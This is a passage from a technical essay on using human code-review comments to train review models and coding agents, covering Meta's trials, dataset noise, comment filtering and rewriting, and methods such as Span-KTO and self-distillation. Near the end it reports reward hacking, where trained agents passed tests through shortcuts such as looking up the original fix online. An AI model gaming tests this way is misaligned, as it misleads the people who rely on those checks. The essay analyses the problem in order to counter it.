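For the second trial, which began on November 22, the team collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen. Reviewers could still open them, and authors saw them as before. The extra time in review fell to 0.4% and the extra viewing time to 1.2%, neither distinguishable from zero. Authors applied patches at about the same rate as in the first trial, so the reviewers' extra work in that trial hadn't made the patches noticeably more acceptable.

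The second trial didn't show that the tool saved time, either. Any saving should appear in the time from publishing to closing a diff, which includes the author's work on fixes. That time was 0.3% longer with AI patches than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fine-tuned models might have done better, but Meta didn't test them against a control group.

Collapsing the patches will presumably reduce the data available for training, because fewer reviewers will approve or disapprove of them. Reviewers' verdicts are valuable because they know what they meant by their comments. The first trial suggests that giving a verdict takes effort, since reviewers have to read the patch properly.

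### What an applied patch proves

Meta counted a patch as applied if the author clicked "Accept" or if the final version of the diff had exactly the same code at the same line numbers. The team added the second rule after discovering that many developers copied patches into their own editors. This rule misses patches that the author moved or slightly reworked, such as by renaming a variable. It may also count some fixes that the author would have written identically without help.

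As at Google, unapplied patches are unreliable examples of bad answers, because Meta's "discarded" group mixes patches that authors rejected with ones they used after modifying. An applied patch is better evidence, since an author who knew the code was willing to use it, and in most cases it had also passed the build, linters and tests.

A patch that an author applies can still be wrong. In Alenezi's example, a reviewer notices that a program accepts a quantity of −3, although it should accept only positive numbers. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. An author could easily apply that patch, since it handles the reviewer's example and passes any test based on it. In Alenezi's example, the author then fixes the zero case, but a later change to a helper function brings the fault back. A count of applied patches taken at the first fix would not reflect either problem.

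The MetaMateCR paper doesn't report how many applied patches caused bugs or were reverted after the merge. Meta has collected this kind of data for RADAR, a newer system that reviews and merges low-risk diffs automatically. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers reverted those diffs a third as often as others, and that the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth. RADAR selects diffs that are unlikely to cause problems, which probably explains much of the difference. Comparing reverts between the two groups in a randomised trial like MetaMateCR's would avoid this selection bias, but it would take many diffs to detect a difference because reverts are rare.

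## Open-source review comments as training data

Google and Meta trained on their own employees' reviews. Academic researchers mostly use public reviews from GitHub. They use scripts to collect the reviews and try to clean them up, since few can pay experts to check thousands of examples as Meta did. Each training example consists of the submitted code, a reviewer's comment on it, and the revised code.

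A triple can train a model for two different tasks. In *code refinement*, the model reads the submitted code and the comment, then writes the revision, as Google's and Meta's tools do. In *comment generation*, the model reads only the submitted code and writes the comment. A triple can be useless for one task but fine for the other, so how much of this data is bad depends on the task.

### How a script builds a triple

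An early 2021 dataset had about 17,000 triples of short Java methods. To keep the model's vocabulary small, the researchers replaced variable names with placeholders like VAR_2, so they had to exclude every revision that introduced a new name, which ruled out many ordinary fixes. A year later, the same group dropped the placeholders and built a dataset ten times as large, described in *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*.

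For the larger dataset, the script searched accepted Java pull requests on GitHub and on Gerrit, another review platform. It looked for methods with a reviewer's comment attached and took the next submitted version of the method as the revision. This gave 382,955 candidates, and cleaning removed 56% of them:

- 86,604 had more than one comment.
- 61,233 were too long for the model.
- 33,005 had an empty comment or unchanged code once the script had stripped out emojis, extra spaces and the like.
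- 28,581 had a comment that asked for nothing, such as "looks good to me".
- 4,815 had a comment in another language, and 918 were duplicates.

The largest cut makes it easier to tell which comment a revision addresses, but it also removes the code that reviewers criticised most. If the upload code from the first section were a single method, the cut would remove it because it has three comments.

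*Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to nine programming languages. Its dataset, called CodeReviewer like its model, has about 150,000 training triples for code refinement and 118,000 training examples for comment generation. Each example shows a *diff hunk*, a group of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. If a later commit in the same pull request changed the commented lines again, the researchers assumed that the comment had helped cause the change. That is often true, but as in Google's records, the later change can also be unrelated to the comment.

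The CodeReviewer model reproduced the human revision exactly in 30% of tests. At 223 million parameters, it is tiny by current standards, but researchers were still publishing work based on its dataset in July 2026.

### Between a quarter and a half of the examples are bad

Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024), in *Code Review Automation*, spent about 105 hours reading 2,291 test examples, all in Java, together with the answers that three automated systems had given. Two people read each example independently, and two others settled any conflicts. They discarded 574 examples (25%) as faulty:

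| Fault | Examples | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear comment | 281 | "ah, ok, that would be clearer" |
| No change requested | 182 | "Awesome work so far, Eli!" |
| Comment ignored | 74 | The author changed the code for some other reason |
| Comment linked to the wrong code | 16 | "there's no need for final in interfaces", attached to code that isn't an interface |

(Another 16 had rarer faults. That makes 569, and the paper doesn't explain the missing five.)

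Ignored comments are probably the most harmful of these for code refinement, because they train a model to respond to a clear request by doing something else. They made up 74 of the 964 refinement examples, or about 8%.

The true noise rate may be somewhat above 25%. The researchers read roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although the systems were wrong most of the time, so the sample under-represents wrong answers. Bad examples should be more common among wrong answers, because a model is unlikely to guess the right revision from a meaningless comment.

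A stricter audit from July 2026 found nearly twice as many problems. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) drew 383 random examples from CodeReviewer's comment-generation training set. Two reviewers judged whether each comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone. They decided that 184 comments (48%) were not, and the researchers call these diff-comment pairs *misaligned*. Of these comments, 98 asked for no action, 25 were too vague, and 61 depended on information outside the diff, such as code elsewhere in the file.

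Without those 61, the rate falls to 32%, close to the 36% that *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) found in 270 labelled comments from the same training set. So most of the difference between the two audits could come from whether a comment that needs outside context counts as bad.

Whether such comments are noise seems to depend on the task and on what the agent can see. The request for audit logging in the upload case is a harmful example for comment generation, because nobody could derive it from the patch, but it's fine for code refinement, where the comment supplies the missing requirement. An agent that can open other files could also derive some of the 61 comments itself. Centellas-Claros and colleagues make a similar argument and suggest using these examples to test whether agents can find the context they need.

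Questions are another borderline case. They account for 56 of the 184 misaligned pairs, and Liu and colleagues give "Why do we have this flag?" as a typical noisy comment. Models seem to learn to ask such questions. In one example from Li and colleagues, a reviewer objected that a change would stop users from understanding how their server was configured. A model trained on the dataset wrote "Why do we need this change?" about the same code, a question that fits almost any patch. But if an author reads "Why do we have this flag?" and removes the flag, the triple shows how to act on a request that the reviewer only implied, which a coding agent needs to learn.

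These comments are hard to sort even for people who agree on a definition. Two members of Liu's team had an agreement score of 0.57 on their first 50 comments, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements.

### Filtering comments with a language model

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model their definitions of valid and noisy comments, and kept only the training data that each model classified as valid. They then trained the CodeReviewer model on each filtered set, and on random subsets of the same sizes to separate the effect of better data from that of less data.

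The main measure was BLEU, which scores the overlap between the model's wording and the human comment in sequences of up to four words, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Valid" in this table refers to 452 test comments that people had judged to be good:

| Training data | Examples | BLEU, all comments | BLEU, valid comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 |
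| Random, same size | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 |
| Random, same size | 87,872 | 5.63 | 6.18 |

The GPT-3.5 filter raised the score on valid comments by 13% with a third of the data. A random third did about as well as the full dataset, so the other two thirds added almost nothing. This is why the filter could work even though it discarded many good comments. In the hand-labelled sample, GPT-3.5 accepted 74 comments, 63 of them good, and rejected another 109 good ones.

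All these scores are very low, partly because there are many ways to word the same criticism. The researchers therefore also rated the models' comments on 100 code changes by hand. Filtering with GPT-3.5 raised the average rating for informativeness from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and for relevance from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. These ratings are more convincing evidence of improvement than the BLEU scores, but the raters didn't judge whether the comments were correct. One of their examples of an informative comment is "Shouldn't this be an assert instead of a throw?", which would get a high score even if the throw was right.

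The best filter also had no access to the code. When GPT-3.5 got the diff along with the comment, its precision fell from 85% to 76%. A filter that uses only the comment can reject chit-chat, but it can't identify comments that are mistaken or don't match the patch. Centellas-Claros and colleagues later added their own categories of misalignment to the prompt, which barely helped. They also tried GPT-4o-mini, which rejected most comments, including most of the good ones. A current model would probably do much better than these old, cheap ones, but it would still need access to the rest of the project to check many of the comments.

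*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposes training methods that treat a reviewer's past experience of writing and reviewing code as a sign of comment quality. This could help with mistaken comments, which a text filter can't catch. It may not help with questions like "Why do we have this flag?", because experienced reviewers write those too.

### Rewriting comments for clarity and civility

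Rewriting is meant to save comments that filtering would discard. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) introduced CuREV, a rewritten version of the CodeReviewer data. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) describes both CuREV and a newer version, CuREV+.

For both versions, Llama-3.1-70B first scored the comments and removed 5,895 as irrelevant, which left 170,718. For CuREV, the same model then rewrote every comment to make it clear, concise and civil without changing its meaning. For CuREV+, it rewrote only the 77,824 comments it had rated poor, using ten randomly chosen good comments as style examples for each rewrite.

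Llama also graded its own rewrites, and it scored them higher than the originals. The paper reports that clarity rose by 30% and conciseness by 4% in CuREV. But the original averages for clarity and conciseness appear to be swapped, because they don't match the paper's breakdown by category. Switching them back gives increases of 16% for clarity and 17% for conciseness.

The researchers then trained a model to generate comments on each version of the dataset. Its BLEU score was 7.71 with the original comments, 11.26 with CuREV and 11.05 with CuREV+. This looks much better than what filtering achieved, but the comparison is unfair because each model had to predict its own dataset's version of the comments. In CuREV, 74% of comments begin with the word "consider", so a model can raise its score just by learning to start that way. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the score.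 It can't explain the whole increase, since only 6% of CuREV+ comments begin with "consider". Still, a language model wrote nearly half of CuREV+, and its text is generally more predictable than text by thousands of different people.

The code refinement test is fairer because the human revision stays the same whichever comment the model reads. Out of 20,000 examples, the model matched the revision exactly 408 times (2.0%) with the original comments, 445 times with CuREV and 463 times (2.3%) with CuREV+. The model read the comments as instructions and hadn't been trained on any of them, so the test shows that rewritten comments are slightly easier to follow, but not whether they are better to learn from.

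Does a rewritten comment still carry a human signal? Some of it survives. A person chose the line and decided that something was wrong with it, and a person wrote the revised code. But the rewrites in the paper often change what the reviewer said:

- A reviewer wrote "Looks incorrect" and asked a colleague to check a change again. The CuREV version names a particular argument as the likely problem, which the reviewer never did.
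- A reviewer asked, with some swearing, which number the code should return for an invalid ID. CuREV turned the question into a recommendation to return 0, and CuREV+ suggested an exception instead.
- A reviewer wanted a modifier changed to "private" and gave no reason. Both versions added one.

These additions may well be good advice, but they come from Llama rather than the reviewers. The rewriting also raised the share of comments that tell the author to do something from 63% to 90% in CuREV, so many reviewers who were only asking or observing now appear to be giving instructions. Like Google's "Done." filter, this leaves an agent with fewer examples of comments that are open to dispute.

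For comment generation, then, training on CuREV partly copies a large model's reviews into a smaller one. The paper doesn't include a useful control, which would be to have Llama review the same code without seeing the human comments and then train the smaller model on those reviews. If the results were just as good, the human comments would have contributed little.

### CoRAL rewards comments that lead to the right fix

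Filtering and rewriting both leave the model imitating a single comment per patch. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their system, CoRAL, starts with CodeLlama-7B, which they first fine-tuned on the original CodeReviewer comments. The model then writes its own comment on each patch and receives a reward for it:

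reward = score − λ × drift

Drift measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how heavily drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the model might learn to produce gibberish that scores well.

The researchers tried two kinds of score, in separate training runs. The *similarity reward* converts the model's comment and the human comment into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how close the two are. The *refinement reward* compares code, without using the human comment's wording. A second CodeLlama, trained to revise code, receives the model's comment, and the reward measures how closely the resulting code matches the human revision. The best version of this reward used CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU designed for code.

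In an example from the paper, a function takes five lines to do something that Python can do in one, and a model comments that the code is "unnecessarily complex and not well-written". This is true, but it doesn't tell the second model what to write. The refinement reward gives a higher score to a comment that names the shorter expression. The similarity reward would give a higher score to the vague comment if the human reviewer had also been vague, so the model learns from the noise in the dataset. For example, where the human reviewer wrote "Awesome work so far, Eli!", similar praise would score highest.

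The refinement reward avoids that problem but depends on the human revision responding to the comment. If the code's author ignored the reviewer and changed something else, CoRAL rewards a comment that asks for that other change. Like edit cost, the reward also ignores how important each change is, so a comment about variable names could score higher than one about a serious bug. A model can also raise its score by dictating the new code without explaining what was wrong with the old code. Such a comment may be fine for an agent that just needs instructions, but a person would learn less from it.

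In the experiments, the median BLEU score rose from 7.05 before reinforcement learning to 7.68 with the similarity reward and 8.67 with the refinement reward. It's surprising that the model came closer to human wording when the reward ignored that wording. One possible reason is that the revised code gives more precise information about what the reviewer wanted than a rough measure of similarity between two sentences.

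The researchers also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to compare comments from before and after training with the refinement reward. It preferred the new comment in 70% of 1,000 cases and the old one in 25%. On 100 pairs that people also judged, o3-mini agreed with them 76% of the time. The researchers didn't run this comparison for the similarity reward, so BLEU is the only evidence that the refinement reward is better.

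## Training coding agents on written criticism

Google's and Meta's models write an edit in response to a review comment. A coding agent has to write its patch before anyone has reviewed it, so training it on criticism should teach it to avoid the mistake. For example, after training on the review comment about endless retries in the upload pull request, the agent should limit the number of retries the next time somebody asks for retry code.

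There are four main routes from that comment to a change in the model:

- A model fixes the code using the comment, and the trainer then has the agent imitate the fixed version, given only the original task.
- The trainer labels the agent's output as bad and makes it less probable.
- The trainer shows the comment to a copy of the agent, checks which parts of the patch become less probable, and trains the agent to match.
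- The trainer turns the comment into an automated test, such as one that simulates a dead server, and rewards patches that pass.

### Fixing the code and imitating the fix

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of the first route. It used CodeGen, a small model that is now very outdated, and a set of beginners' Python exercises. In one exercise, the model had to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but its program added up the three lowest numbers regardless of sign. A paid annotator wrote that the code needed to ignore negatives and zero.

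A second copy of the model, trained on 44 human repairs, then rewrote the program using that feedback. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it passed the exercise's tests, which left 78 rewrites from 128 exercises. Finally, they trained the original model to produce each rewrite from the task description alone.

On 100 other exercises, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 26% to 36%. Training on people's own repairs of the same 78 programs gave 33%. That gap is only about three exercises, and the 36% model also benefited from the 44 extra human repairs, so the comparison isn't good evidence that criticism beats correction. It does show that people don't have to write every repair themselves. Their help was still expensive, as feedback and a repair for one program took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

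The rewriting model also did worse when the feedback covered several bugs at once. Current models would do much better, but the problem is relevant to pull requests, where reviewers often raise several issues together.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combined this route with reinforcement learning. They found that if a model makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again, ordinary reinforcement learning improves the second attempt but barely changes the first. The model gets better at using criticism without getting better at avoiding it. They therefore used the second attempts to train the model's response to the original request, with this score for each one:

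score = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and all eight are correct after criticism. Subtracting the first attempts' average gives each second attempt a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the second attempts' average, the more usual choice, would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing when the criticism worked best. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles, competition maths and creative writing. Song and colleagues didn't test it on coding agents, and the critiques came from a judge, not human reviewers.

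### Half a million exchanges with a coding assistant

The second route needs only a judgment of what the agent wrote, not a corrected version. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team applied it to remarks that senior engineers at the company had made while using a coding assistant in their daily work. The engineers were instructing the assistant, not formally reviewing pull requests, but their messages often criticised what it had just done.

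A judge model, Qwen-Plus, read each session and labelled every user message as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous response. It had to cite words from the message as evidence and lean towards neutral when the message was ambiguous. Its instructions included examples like these:

| The engineer's message | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "This time it works", followed by a new request | Positive | Explicit approval |
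| "The formatting is fine, but the sorting logic is wrong" | Negative | Criticism overrides praise |
| "Add a 'remember me' feature." | Neutral | A new request doesn't evaluate the last response |
| "Use session-based authentication instead." | Neutral | The engineer hadn't specified a method before |

The last rule is a good one. In the upload case, it would separate the missing cap, which is a mistake, from the audit logging, which nobody had asked for.

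The data covers 125,528 sessions and 535,737 rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response. Excluding each session's opening message, 76.6% of user messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that users pushed back in nearly half of turns. The Qwen judge's tendency to label messages neutral may explain part of the difference, although the users and agents also differed.

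Over half of the criticisms (56.6%) were about code that didn't work, and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests. The rest included complaints that the assistant had left something out, done more than the engineer wanted, or taken too long. Praise was often for something other than code. In several of the paper's examples, such as "do it", the engineer is approving a plan the assistant hasn't carried out yet.

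It's hard to tell how accurate the labels are, because the paper doesn't compare them with human labels. The judge rated 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations as reasonable, but it read the sessions with most of the tool output removed, so it often couldn't have checked whether the code worked. The paper also reports that 60.8% of rounds in failed sessions were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same judge decided which sessions had failed.

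### Making whole responses more or less probable

The team's main training method, Span-KTO, builds on KTO, an earlier method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need preference pairs. This suits the data well because the sessions contained about 79,000 clear and reasonable criticisms, but only 9,253 cases where the assistant then produced a correction that the engineer accepted.

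A *span* here is the agent's whole response to one user request. For each praised or criticised span *S*, the method first measures how much training has changed its probability:

r(S) = Σ [log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

The sum runs over every token in the span. *y_t* is the token at position *t*, *y_<t* is the output before it, and *x* is the context given to the model. π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, with trainable weights θ, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. If *r(S)* is positive, the span has become more probable.

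Next, the method compares *r(S)* with a running average, *z*, of the values for recent spans:

z ← αz + (1 − α)r̄

a = r(S) − z

Here *r̄* is the average for the current batch of examples, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly *z* moves. The loss, which training tries to lower, depends on the label:

- praised span: loss = −λ_w σ(βa)
- criticised span: loss = −λ_l σ(−βa)

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability, and λ_w and λ_l are the weights on praise and criticism. The total loss is the average over these spans plus the ordinary imitation loss on neutral responses:

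total = average span loss − average of log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) over neutral tokens

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent for upload code, and the agent writes 40 lines that retry forever. The engineer complains that the program never stops. The agent caps the number of retries, and the engineer replies that it works now. The agent's first response is a criticised span, and its second is a praised one.

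Suppose the praised and criticised spans are each 500 tokens long, both λs are 1, and β is 0.01, the best value in the team's experiments. Before training, *r*, *z* and *a* are all 0, so each span has a loss of −0.5. Training then makes the tokens in the praised span about 10% more probable on average, and those in the criticised span about 10% less. As a result, *r* is roughly +50 for the praised span and −50 for the criticised one, while *z* stays at 0. Both losses fall to −σ(0.5), or −0.62.

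The curve also flattens out, so by the time *r* reaches −500 for the criticised span, training pushes the span's probability down only about a 38th as strongly as at the start. Without some flattening like this, training could keep lowering the probability of criticised text indefinitely and damage the model.

A weakness of Span-KTO is that it treats every token in a span the same way. Only a few of the agent's 40 lines caused the endless retries, but Span-KTO makes all 40 less probable. To offset this, it relies on code similar to the good lines appearing in praised and neutral responses, which makes such code more probable.

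### What the remarks improved

The team compared Span-KTO with plain supervised fine-tuning on every response, regardless of its label. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real issues from Python projects, plain fine-tuning reached 54.2% and Span-KTO reached 59.8%. On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark of software engineering tasks, plain fine-tuning reached 14.8% and Span-KTO reached 28.1%.

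Both levels are low by current standards, but the differences are large. The SWE-bench result is especially useful because automated tests, rather than Alibaba's engineers, determine the score. The model must therefore have learned more than the engineers' personal tastes.

The improvement on SWE-bench Verified may be somewhat overstated, because the team reports the best saved version of each model and tuned β on the same benchmark. With β at 0.02, the score was 56.35%, which would cut the gain from 5.6 points to about 2. A second pass through the training data also made a large difference. Averaged over three SWE-bench benchmarks, the best Span-KTO model from the first pass scored 42.2%, barely above plain fine-tuning's 41.8%, while a second pass raised the score to 47.8%. The team doesn't report how many passes the plain fine-tuned model had.

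There was also no run with shuffled labels, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the engineers' verdicts and how much from the new loss function. In a small check of this kind in 2023, Chen and colleagues gave a model feedback about a different program, and the share of programs it could repair within ten attempts fell from 13.8% to 4.0%.

Span-KTO also changed how the agent behaved on tasks it failed. A judge model scored it 34.5% higher than the plain model on efficiency and 26.5% higher on communication. The agent made fewer pointless retries and explained more clearly what had gone wrong, which addressed two complaints from engineers in the sessions. Merge labels would be a poor signal for teaching this behavior, since a failed pull request gets the same label whether or not the agent explained the problem.

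### Rejected work is still worth imitating

Before settling on Span-KTO, the team tried a simpler method called *reweighting*. The model still imitates everything, but each token's contribution to the loss gets a weight that depends on its label:

loss = −average of w(p_t) log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here *p_t* is the label of the response that contains token *t*, and *w* is the weight for that label. Neutral responses have a weight of 1. The team tried several weights for criticised responses:

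| Weight on criticised responses | Average over three SWE-bench benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 (dropped from the loss) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (plain fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Discarding rejected work lowered the score by 4.6 points compared with imitating all of it. Removing entire sessions that had failed or been abandoned didn't help much either.

Dropping criticised responses from a dataset also removes good steps, because most of a criticised response is likely to be fine. An agent may read a dozen files, find the right function and run the tests before it makes one mistake, but the judge marks the entire response as negative. Difficult tasks probably also attract more criticism, so a dataset without criticised responses would contain easier and less varied tasks.

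The amount of lost data is a less convincing explanation, because criticised responses make up only about 15% of all rounds. In the public review data from the previous section, a comment-writing model trained on a random third of the examples did about as well as one trained on the full set. That was a different task with a much smaller model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

These results are weak evidence for the exact weights. Half weight oddly did worse than both zero and 0.8, and some of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. The recommended setting also raised the weight on praised responses to 1.2, so the lower weight on criticism may not account for all of the setting's 2.6-point gain.

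Rejected work is also not worth keeping if the agent that produced it was much weaker than the model in training. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on logged chatbot conversations in which users had often been dissatisfied. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the replies came from older models such as GPT-3.5, so the small model was imitating replies worse than its own. A company with several years of agent pull requests would have the same problem with the oldest ones.

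### From agent sessions to formal reviews

Nobody on the Qwen team trained on pull-request reviews, and there are several reasons why the results might not carry over.

In a session, the critic is normally the person who set the task. They know what they wanted, and they often run the code and paste in the error message. A code reviewer may have had no part in the original request and may only read the patch. The criticisms about broken code, which make up 56.6% of all criticisms, are therefore probably more reliable than a typical review comment and less concerned with style and design.

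Session remarks also cover behavior that a reviewer never sees because it doesn't change the patch. One engineer complained that the assistant had been "spinning for almost half an hour", and another told it not to wait for them. A model that learned only from reviews would miss this kind of feedback and might lose the gains in efficiency and communication as a result.

The timing also differs, since the engineers commented after each response, while a reviewer usually comments once the agent has finished. If a whole pull request counted as one span, the agent might get a single negative label for several hours of work. But reviewers attach comments to particular lines, so a trainer could lower the probability of only those lines. That might fix the biggest weakness of Span-KTO, although the commented line isn't always the one that caused the problem. The Qwen study doesn't test spans smaller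 than a full response.

### Scoring the same code before and after the criticism

The third route tries to find the faulty tokens automatically. It scores the agent's output twice with the same model, once with only the original request in the context and once with the criticism added. The difference for each token is:

A_t = log π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where *f* is the feedback and the other symbols are the same as before. In an example from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n."

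Suppose the "+" had a probability of 0.95 without the feedback and 0.05 with it. Then *A_t* = log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9, and training makes the "+" less likely. The word "return" is about as likely either way, so its score is close to 0 and training barely changes its probability.

This is *self-distillation*. Distillation normally trains a model to match a stronger one, but here the stronger model is the same one with the feedback in its context, which the researchers call the self-teacher. The full method compares all the likely next tokens at each position:

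loss = Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t))

KL measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Training adjusts only the version without criticism, because otherwise the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the criticism.

In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments on competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% with self-distillation, 42.7% with fine-tuning on correct answers it had written with the feedback in view, and 41.2% with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses only a score for each attempt. Self-distillation helped smaller models much less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with GRPO. The method depends on the model understanding what the feedback implies about its code, so it should work better with stronger models.

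However, the feedback in these experiments was error messages and failed tests, not human comments. The self-teacher also saw a correct solution whenever the model had found one in another attempt. Partway through training, a model with both kinds of help had reached 48.3%, compared with 39.9% for one with only the error messages. Review comments often come without a solution, so the lower figure may be a better guide to training on them.

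Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the same method to people's messages in 14,000 real chatbot conversations selected for signs of feedback. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on general helpfulness and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard maths and coding prompts. With randomly chosen conversations, the maths and coding score fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.4%. In the examples they inspected, an unrelated follow-up such as a multiplication question produced scores near zero, so the method partly filters out irrelevant messages by itself.

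Self-distillation doesn't check whether relevant feedback is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Honest feedback can also mislead the model. If a reviewer writes "log each retry in the audit log", the model will assign logging code a higher probability when it has that comment in its context. Training then pushes the agent to add audit logging to tasks that never mention it. The judge in the Qwen study would have labelled such a request neutral, but self-distillation has no such labelling step unless the trainer adds one.

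Researchers have started to use self-distillation for coding agents, whose sessions are much longer than a chatbot reply. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model with short hints inserted at the step where the agent could have done better, such as a bad tool call. The hints are constructed for training, so Cursor can choose where they go and what they cover. But reviewers comment on the finished patch, so someone would have to work out which of the agent's earlier steps caused the problem before using their comments in the same way.

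*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent on users' replies and corrections as they use it. But *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest improvements from simply adding feedback to the self-teacher's context, and proposes also training the agent to predict the feedback. Song and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict written critiques, which beat ordinary reinforcement learning on their puzzle, maths and writing tasks. For a coding agent, this would mean learning to predict a reviewer's comments on its patch.

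### Turning a review comment into a test

A test is the most direct way to check whether an agent has avoided a particular mistake. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* shows how to make one from a human comment. In one pull request, a reviewer noticed that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the list `[1]`. The resulting test calls the function with `[1]` and checks that it returns `False`.

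To build these tests, a language model reads the comment and the code before and after the fix. Its test must fail on the old version and pass on the new one. If it doesn't, the model sees the error and tries again, up to three attempts in total. Most comments don't make it through the process:

| Stage | Comments left |
|---|---|
| Original human comments | 1,313 |
| Specific enough to check | 595 |
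| Test fails before the fix and passes after it | 481 |
| A coding agent can pass the test after reading the comment | 234 |

The last step removed over half of the remaining tests. Claude Code had still failed these tests after reading the reviewer's comment and revising the patch. The agent was probably at fault in some cases, but a test can also require details of the human fix that the comment never mentioned. Using such a test as a reward would penalize an agent for failing to guess those details.

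Of the 234 final tests, only 42 run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the source, for example by looking for a particular name or pattern. So about 3% of the original comments became tests of behaviour. Inspecting the source is reasonable when a reviewer asks for a different design, but it is risky as a reward, because an agent might learn to include the expected text without fixing the problem.

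The benchmark's creators suggest training only as a future use. A trainer would also need to know how often a test passes when the problem is still there. Alenezi measured this on small artificial Python programs, for checks written from the review comment alone. These checks passed in 13% of the cases where the problem was still present. The rate could be much higher in real projects, where comments are vaguer and code is more complicated.

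Agents also find ways to pass tests without doing the work. In a separate experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used tests from real pull requests as the reward. Across three SWE-bench benchmarks, 28.6% of the trained model's attempts on average passed the tests but used a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original pull request online. Penalising these shortcuts during training cut that share to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a suspicious shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Tests made from public review comments would need similar protection, because the merged fix is usually public too.

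## Human-corrected code as the preferred answer

Reviewers sometimes fix the code themselves instead of commenting, as the maintainer did in the upload pull request. The record then contains two versions of the same patch, the agent's original and the reviewer's improved version. The trainer doesn't have to interpret a comment, but still has to decide how to use the two versions.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a correction can serve as three different training signals. A trainer can have the model imitate the corrected version, mark that version as better than the original, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty. They worked out when each signal should do best and tested the first two, but on summaries and emails, not code.

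### Three objectives from one correction

Let *x* be the request, *y* the agent's answer and *y′* the corrected version. In the upload case, *y* is the agent's 40 lines and *y′* is the 48 lines that the maintainer merged. As before, π is the model being trained and π_ref is its frozen copy.

Imitation ignores *y* completely:

maximise log π(y′ | x)

This makes all 48 lines more probable, including the 7 lines of audit logging. The model is trained on a version that caps retries, but nothing in the training data marks leaving out the cap as a mistake.

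For preference training, Misra and colleagues use *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Older methods train a separate model to predict which answer people prefer, then use its predictions as a reward. DPO skips that model and learns from the pairs directly:

m = log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

loss = −log σ(βm)

The margin *m* measures how much training has raised the corrected answer relative to the original. Before training it is 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, a margin of 30 reduces the loss to 0.05. Every difference between the two patches contributes to the margin, so the model learns to prefer the cap, the new variable names and the audit logging.

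The penalty starts from the edit cost, *c* = Δ(y, y′). Counting changed lines gives 28 for the upload patch. Misra and colleagues count words instead, using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The trainer fits a model *f* to predict this cost, and then uses reinforcement learning on the agent's own new answers:

minimise the average of f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

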